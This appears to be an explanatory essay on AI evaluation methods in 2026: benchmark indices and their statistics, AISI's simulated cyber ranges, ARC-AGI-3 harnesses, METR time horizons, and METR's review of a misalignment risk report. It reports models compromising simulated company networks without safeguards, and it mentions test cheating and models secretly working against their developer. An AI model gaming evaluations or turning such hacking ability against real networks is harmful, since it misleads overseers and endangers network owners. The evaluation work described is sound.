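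Other skills are harder to test this way. Programmers fix new bugs every day, and a model released before a fix can't have been trained on it. But the fix has no scheduled date, and someone has to check that the bug report contains enough information and that the test would accept a different but equally good fix. For a task such as writing a useful business plan, there is no later measurement to compare the answer with.

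Evaluators can also produce the answers themselves, but they have to pay for the experiments. For the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how cells respond when researchers silence a gene, the Arc Institute produced data on 300 genes. It released 150 for training, used 50 for a live leaderboard and held back 100 for the final ranking. Once it publishes the data on those 100, another blind round will need new experiments.

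General-purpose AI models could take part in CAMEO itself. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents can predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they couldn't. An agent with access to such databases might find the answer to an old target, but not to one whose structure the PDB has yet to release. Each new model could have its first scores within two weeks of its release if someone connected it to CAMEO as a server. Those scores would provide little evidence about the model's other abilities or its safety.

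A rolling test with new questions also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose model A scores 70% in spring and model B scores 65% on different questions in autumn. If an older model took both tests and scored 60% in spring and 50% in autumn, the autumn questions were probably harder, and B's 15-point lead over the older model is more impressive than A's 10-point lead. CAMEO encourages participants to keep their old servers running for this purpose, and it runs a fixed version of AlphaFold 3 on every target. For a test of AI models, the safest reference would be a model with downloadable weights, since evaluators could keep running their own copy.

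## Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis: scoring AI models as they are released

People who compare general-purpose AI models often can't keep a fixed reference model running as CAMEO does, because developers withdraw old models. They use collections of existing tests and replace tests that become too easy for the models.

Two running comparisons of this kind are the Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Each combines many test results into one score per model, but they handle changes in the tests very differently.

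### What goes into each index

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests under the same conditions and takes a weighted average of the results. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, the version in use in November 2026:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for simulated business projects | 15% |
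| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source projects | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific work on a computer | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |
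| AutomationBench-AA | Automate office work across simulated business apps | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |

Software grades some of the answers, and other AI models grade the rest. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the grading, which reduces the risk of scores being biased towards models from the same company as the grader.

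Epoch AI uses more tests, 41 in its overview of the ECI, but a model needs only four scores to enter the index. Epoch AI says it runs some tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. It then estimates how capable each model is from its scores and the difficulty of those particular tests.

### How long a new model waits for a score

The next table compares ten release dates with the dates on which Artificial Analysis published a score or an article about the model.

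| Model | Release (2026) | Score or article | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 February | 19 February | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 17 April | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 21 July | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (first customers) | 3 September | 3 September | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 22 September | 0 |
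| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 30 September | −13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 28 October | −13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 9 November | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 18 November | 0 |

Only Opus 4.7 had to wait, and its score may have appeared before the article did. For Argon and Carbon, the scores came out while Google was still limiting the models to selected users. (Argon's score appeared exactly seven weeks before Neon's release, which explains why Artificial Analysis counted four Google models in seven weeks.)

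Such short delays are possible because evaluators can start early. Artificial Analysis's (2026) results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are dated 18 February, the day before the model's release. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reproduces a post in which Artificial Analysis mentions a pre-release evaluation for Anthropic. The firm may have had some of these models for days or weeks, so the table doesn't show how long the evaluations took.

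Epoch AI says it often adds test results on the day of a model's release. The model's ECI value can take longer because it requires four scores, and Epoch AI doesn't produce all of them itself.

Running the tests is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the average cost at $26.54 per task, weighted by each test's share of the index. The full run used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. At Anthropic's prices, the output would cost $11,000. The input would add about $4,500 even if all of it qualified for the 98% discount on repeated text, so the run cost roughly $15,500 or more. In February, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a full run of the index cost between $547 and $2,486, depending on the model. The tests have changed since then, and Fable 5.2 is unusually expensive, so these figures don't give a general rate of increase.

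Calculating the ECI costs almost nothing by comparison because the statistical fit takes a few seconds, but someone still has to pay for the test results it uses.

### Twelve days in first place

On 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version of the Intelligence Index with a score of 58. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon took first place a day later with 59. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on 9 November, ending Carbon's lead after 12 days. Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, the day after it lost first place.

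Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, which put it third behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Carbon had fallen from first to fourth at best in three weeks, although its score had risen by a point to 60. Earlier leaders had stayed first a little longer, Opus 5.5 for 36 days and Fable 5.1 for at most 21. Fable 5.2 still led on 19 November, when Voss (2026) wrote about it in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*.

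Some of these changes at the top are small. Carbon led Opus 5.5 by about one point, which is what a model gains on the index by solving five more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. The six-point gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is harder to dismiss.

A model's score also remains useful after the model loses first place, because many customers would never have chosen the top model. Neon at its "high" setting matched Carbon at less than half the cost per task. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. For these customers, a score is useful for as long as they can buy the model and compare it with the alternatives.

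### Putting different tests on one scale

That second condition is hard to meet when the tests keep changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

The method gives each model one number, its capability, and gives each test two numbers, its difficulty and its slope. The expected score is:

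*score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))*

Here *σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the curve is steep, and a slightly better model may go from failing most of them to solving most of them.

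In the invented example below, both tests have a slope of 2, and only model B has taken both.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

Turning the formula around gives the gap between a model and a test:

*capability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope*

If the old test's difficulty is set to 0, model A's score of 50% gives it a capability of 0. Model B scored 88% on that test. Since ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) is about 2, dividing by the slope of 2 gives B a capability of 1. B scored 12% on the new test, which puts its capability 1 below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2. Model C scored 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 2. C is therefore two units ahead of A, although they took no test in common. The formula also predicts that C would get 98% on the old test and A would get 2% on the new one.

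In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and these four scores would be too few to estimate them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They used a program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that made the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale once used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, at 142. That model scored 78% on one mathematics test and 19% on a harder one, so neither percentage alone is a good measure of its capability.

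### Why scores near the maximum reveal little

Suppose the old test has 100 questions. If a model improves from 50 correct answers to 51, its estimated capability rises by 0.02. If it improves from 98 to 99, the estimate rises by 0.35, about 18 times as much. A lucky guess or a badly worded question can therefore have a large effect on a strong model's estimate. With a perfect score, the formula on its own gives an infinite capability, because the test can't show where the model's limits are.

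Mistakes in the answer key also distort comparisons. If two of the 100 official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and the formula gives it the same result as model C, however much better it is.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, since few models had yet done well on them. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for areas such as mathematics. It includes a model in one of these only if the model scored between 5% and 95% on at least two tests, which keeps out the least informative results.

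### When a linking model disappears or changes

Model B links the two tests. Without it, the program could still fit A's score on the old test and C's score on the new one, but the new test's difficulty could be 2 or 5, and the estimate of C's capability would change with it. The program would still print a value for C, because it is set to choose small numbers when the data allow more than one answer. That value would reflect the program's settings rather than evidence about C.

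Once a developer retires a model, evaluators can't run new tests on it, although its old scores remain valid and evaluators who saved its answers can grade them again. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, can therefore link only tests that evaluators ran on it during its 56 days on Google's API. Comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2027 may require a chain of several such links, and an error in any of them carries over to everything after it. Each link is more reliable when the tests have many models in common. Epoch AI tests older models as well as recent ones, which helps as long as the older ones are still available.

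A developer can also change a model without changing its name. In the example, suppose that B improves from 1 to 1.5 after taking the old test and before taking the new one. It would then score 27% on the new test instead of 12%. Epoch AI's method would still use a capability of 1 for B, so it would estimate the new test's difficulty at 1.5 instead of 2. Because C scored 50% on that test, its capability would also be estimated at 1.5 instead of 2. The error would affect every model that had taken only the new test, and it would make progress look slower than it was.

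Running the old test again would reveal the change, since B would now score about 95%. Precise labels are an easier precaution. Epoch AI's data include the date and setting in names such as "gpt-5-nano-2025-08-07_high". Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek models with suffixes such as 0731 and 0813, which distinguish revised versions of the V4 family. But labels don't help if requests go to a different model. Google now routes requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, so an evaluator who didn't know this would record the newer model's score under the older one's name.

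The version that a developer gives evaluators for early access might differ from the one it sells. PulseAugur's *Artificial Analysis leads independent LLM benchmarking with unbiased evals*, a machine-written summary, mentions that Artificial Analysis uses a "mystery shopper" approach to stop developers from manipulating results. The firm could do this by buying access anonymously after the launch and repeating some of the tests.

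Evaluators also depend on models as graders. Two of the models that grade AA-Briefcase are Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers will eventually withdraw. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its graders in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. A larger change could make new models look better or worse than old ones for reasons unrelated to their performance.

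### An index that changes by version

Artificial Analysis revises its Intelligence Index by replacing tests and changing their weights, and gives each revision a new version number. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed another and gave more weight to tasks that models perform as agents. Version 4.2 followed on 4 September, version 4.3 on 7 September and version 5 on 27 October.

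A score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the tests produced it. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, but the November score came from a harder set of tests. The table shows how four models scored under different versions.

| Model | February, version 4.0 | 30 September, version 4.3 | 27 October, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 57 | 30 | – |
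| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 52 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 53 | 50 |

The February score comes from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and the September scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Astra and Argon had the same score at the end of September and were seven points apart four weeks later. One score rose and the other fell, so no simple conversion between versions of the index can produce both results. The models had presumably not changed, so the gap reflects a different choice of tests.

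Some of the drop in scores between versions is deliberate. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, but version 5 leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the other 40. If it also solved the omitted 30, its score on the full test would be about 78%. Removing those questions leaves more room for better models to score higher, but the new scores can't be compared directly with those from earlier versions.

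Artificial Analysis could in principle repair the break between versions by running all the old models on the new tests, but this would be expensive, and impossible for retired models. According to Globaia, version 5 initially covered only the newest models. Globaia therefore switched its dashboard of AI progress to the ECI in November. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of AI models, keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 apart and marks models without a new score as "N/A".

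The ECI avoids such breaks by recalculating every model's value whenever new data arrive, but this means an old model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Artificial Analysis prefers to keep scores stable within a version. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings by comparing models' work in pairs, and these ratings can move as new models join. The firm therefore freezes the rating that counts towards a model's total on the day it adds the model.

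The Intelligence Index is probably the better guide for someone choosing a model this month, since it scores all the candidates on the same up-to-date tests. A linked scale works better for measuring progress over several years. Artificial Analysis seems to agree, because it also launched Progress Index with version 5. Its *AI Trends* describes Progress Index as an estimate from item response theory, the branch of statistics that inspired the ECI.

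### Limits, and how the organisations respond

A single number doesn't show what a model is good at. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model, but on tests with more than 40 scores, their predictions explained an average of 81% of the differences between models. The prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images.

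Equal distances on the ECI may also not represent equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that stretching the scale could turn a straight line into a curve, with no evidence to show which is right. This objection does not affect the order of the models, but it weakens claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

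The test set-up can matter as much as the model. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for ten times the cost. More effort doesn't always help. On GDP.pdf, Neon scored 33.4% at "high" and 28.0% at the setting above it. Artificial Analysis therefore uses standard conditions, publishes its prompts and lists effort settings separately. Epoch AI also keeps conditions consistent in its own tests, but the outside scores it collects may come from different set-ups. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, calls for infrastructure to make scores properly comparable.

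Developers might report only their best results, and models might have seen the test questions in training. To counter selective reporting, Epoch AI includes its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. To reduce the risk that models train on the questions, it blocks automated programs from reading its detailed test logs. It acknowledges that developers can still optimise for particular tests, and that makers of models with downloadable weights may do so more aggressively. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. This protects against accidental leaks, but evaluators still have to send the questions to the developer's servers when they test a model hosted there.

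Contamination seems to matter more for trends than for rankings. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used similarly linked test scores to measure how fast the price of AI of a given quality had fallen. Leaving out the tests suspected of contamination hardly changed the models' ranking (agreement of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but it changed the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a trend based on the same scores is right.

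Both organisations also depend on developers for access. A model that a company uses only internally has no public score unless the company allows a test. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal tests, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation. Few results connect those tests to Epoch AI's public data, so the two sets of values aren't comparable.

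Both indices mainly measure what models can do, and only to a small extent whether they are safe. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule along the way, and AA-Omniscience penalises made-up answers, but these have little weight in the total. Carbon's rate of made-up answers was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon, which lowered its score by about a third of a point on an index where it gained nine points. Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, the Cyber ECI, can show that a model has become better at hacking, but not whether the developer's safeguards would stop a customer from using that ability.

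## Cyber ranges, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons: tests that models outgrow

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can drop a test that has become too easy only if someone has built a harder one, and models keep improving while people build it. Three demanding tests have records detailed enough to compare, roughly, how long a test lasts with how long it takes to build.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

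The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts.

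AISI counts the steps each model completes, so The Last Ones could distinguish between models before any of them finished it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. AISI still expected that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the most capable models. No model had finished a second range, Cooling Tower, by April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

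AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI published these results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
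|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

(GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).)

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the conditions favoured the models. The models ran without their safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to attacks. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models easier access to the protected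 part of the network than AISI had intended.

Nobody knows whether the models would have succeeded without this mistake. AISI can correct the router, but that would slightly change the test, so it would need to rerun all three models before comparing them with later ones.

The range can no longer rank the two Astra models by success rate. Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove a 100% success rate, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result. Time and cost still separate the models, because GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast and about 60% cheaper. The results are also useful for judging risk, as AISI considers them support for OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

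Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that its chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. If AISI had only just finished the range, work began around June, before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the range on every attempt, so it would have been hard enough for OpenAI's best model of that summer. But GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, so Zero Energy was probably too easy before it was finished.

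### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on people and found that humans can solve all of them. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that frontier models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. But it also has a score of 70.3%, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves.

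| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 18 November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

(The November date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), and the Fable score from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.)

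A game takes many moves, so it matters what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse its previous work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had recommended both features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. With both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

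Comparing GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness with GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the adapted one gives a gain of 37 points in under three months. The gain is 7.6 points when both models use the standard harness and 0.1 when both use the adapted one. Mixing the scores can also reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score of 100% is higher than Fable 5.2's standard score of 79%, but Fable leads by almost nine points when both use the standard harness.

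Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, much as common forcing data do in CMIP. The score with the adapted harness is closer to what a customer could get from an OpenAI model, since a programmer building an agent would probably turn these features on. The adapted harness was also cheaper. At the "high" effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817 with it and 54.8% for $40,705 with the standard one.

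The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role. The harness made a large difference, but GPT-6 Astra had already reached 62.7% without it, on a test that every model had failed in March. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of ARC Prize's separate competition for systems that can run offline reached 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

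### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person.

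METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

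*chance of success = σ(slope × log₂(horizon ÷ task length))*

Here σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch AI also uses, and log₂ counts doublings. Unlike Epoch AI, METR fixes a task's difficulty in advance, based on how long humans take to complete it. A model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would complete 50% of four-hour tasks, 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half, meaning it would complete 80% of tasks of that length.

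The model's attempts should take only about a day, but METR often has to restart runs, repair tasks and check for cheating, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR added Opus 4.6 to its list 15 days after the model's release, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55 days after. In May it still had no estimate for Opus 4.7, and it warns that it may skip some models.

### A task set that became too short

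METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks range in length from one second to 16 hours. The best models could do most of them by the end of 2025, so METR (2026) released a larger set on 29 January 2026. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it changed another 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of these.

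The models had not changed, but their horizons did:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as this GPT-4 version's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed its testing software, but thinks the new tasks and random noise explain most of the differences. It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

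In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra described the new set as nearly saturated too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

This happens for the same reason that scores near the maximum are uninformative on other tests. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and the slope is again 1. A model that completes 90% of them has an estimated horizon of 73 hours, and one that completes 95% has an estimated horizon of 123 hours. If each model makes 20 attempts, that 50-hour difference comes from one extra success. Both estimates also assume that the curve keeps the same shape beyond the longest task, which nobody has tested.

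METR published its next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

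The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Doublings may also differ in difficulty depending on the length of the horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

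### Test life compared with building time

In the table, a test's life ends when the best model reaches the limit, even before full saturation, because the test can no longer measure improvements over that model.

| Test | First used | Best model at the limit | Test life | Time to build the test or a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, by runs solved | 2026 | In the first tests | None | Five months |
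| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | March 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Five to six months | About ten months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Not yet | Eight months or more | About ten months |
| METR's January task set | 29 January 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 99 days | Up to 295 days |

The building times are rough estimates. For ARC-AGI-3, we counted the ten months between the paper introducing its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, and its own, though work may have started earlier. For METR, we counted the 295 days from the January release, when it said it was prioritizing harder evaluations, to the November results, though its staff were also doing other work. METR's old and new task sets share most of their tasks, and if they count as one test, it lasted 415 days.

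Dividing building time by test life gives a ratio comparable to that of turnaround time to model life. The ratio is about 3 for METR's January set and a little under 2 for the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3. At a ratio of 3, an evaluator that starts a new test only when the last one comes into use will have no adequate test for two-thirds of the time. To avoid the gap, the evaluator would need about three tests in development at once, each aimed at stronger models than the one before.

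A longer-lasting test would be another solution. If horizons grow at a steady rate, this formula gives the time until models reach the limit:

*time left = doubling time × log₂(longest task ÷ current horizon)*

On METR's January tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The 16-hour limit was three times as long, or 1.6 doublings away. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Counting from Opus 4.5's release on 24 November 2025, a model would first reach the limit in about mid-June 2026 on the slower trend and mid-April on the faster one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. This is only one case, but it suggests that evaluators can sometimes predict when models will outgrow a test.

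The formula also shows why long-lasting tests are difficult to build. Suppose the best model can do tasks that take a person one working week, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and a new test takes five months to build and should then last a year. In those 17 months the horizon would grow about 26-fold, so the test would need tasks that take a person half a year. Timing several people on each task would take years of skilled work, and the last results would arrive after the test was due to start. METR already relies on estimates for most of its long tasks, and would have to rely on them even more.

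### What it costs to keep a test useful

Test builders can include tasks that no current model can do. The security firm Irregular divides its FrontierCyber test into four levels. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite level leaves room for future models. Every model scores zero on it, so it keeps results comparable and requires only the work of building it. But a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to its first success, and people can misjudge which tasks a model will find hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones. An unsolved task might also be impossible. Zero Energy has no planted weakness, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there were little evidence of its ability until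 GPT-6 Astra showed that the range could be beaten.

Evaluators can also keep tests in reserve so that developers can't train on them. This protects against models having seen the answers, as CASP's use of confidential structures does, but better models can still pass the tests. For example, OpenAI's models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

Another option is to rebuild tests with fresh tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt test leaves room for higher scores. But the 61-point drop could mean that the model had seen the older vulnerabilities in training, or that the newer ones are harder. Running an older model on both versions, if one is still available, would help to tell these explanations apart.

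If AI models could write good tests, the supply of tests might grow as fast as the models' abilities. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Software can produce endless variations of a puzzle more easily, but a model that has mastered the puzzle will probably solve most of the variations too.

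METR's results suggest that models take longer to outgrow tasks that require judgement. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are harder to mark than code that either runs or doesn't, so a test made of them would probably take longer to return results.

The easiest way to keep a test useful for longer is to limit the resources a model can use. AISI also has a set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, on which it calculates its own time horizons. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Even under this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit, so a score obtained under the limit can greatly understate what an attacker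 with a modest budget could do.

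## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: how long an expert assessment takes

Experts have to judge whether a company's models might secretly work against it by weighing test results, past incidents and safeguards, because nobody has a measure of this risk comparable to AISI's count of how often a model takes over a simulated network. In October 2026, METR published such a judgement about the models Anthropic had in July.

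### From July to November

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers the models that existed on 15 July. One section is about misalignment, when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and on Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

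| Date (2026) | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Date to which the risk report applies | 0 |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | 9 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the risk report | 30 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | 48 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | 69 |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces closer access for METR | 92 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment section | 97 |
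| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the section on automated research | 113 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | 117 |

Anthropic released three models in the 97 days between the date of the claim and METR's review of it, roughly in line with its pace of one release every 40 days.

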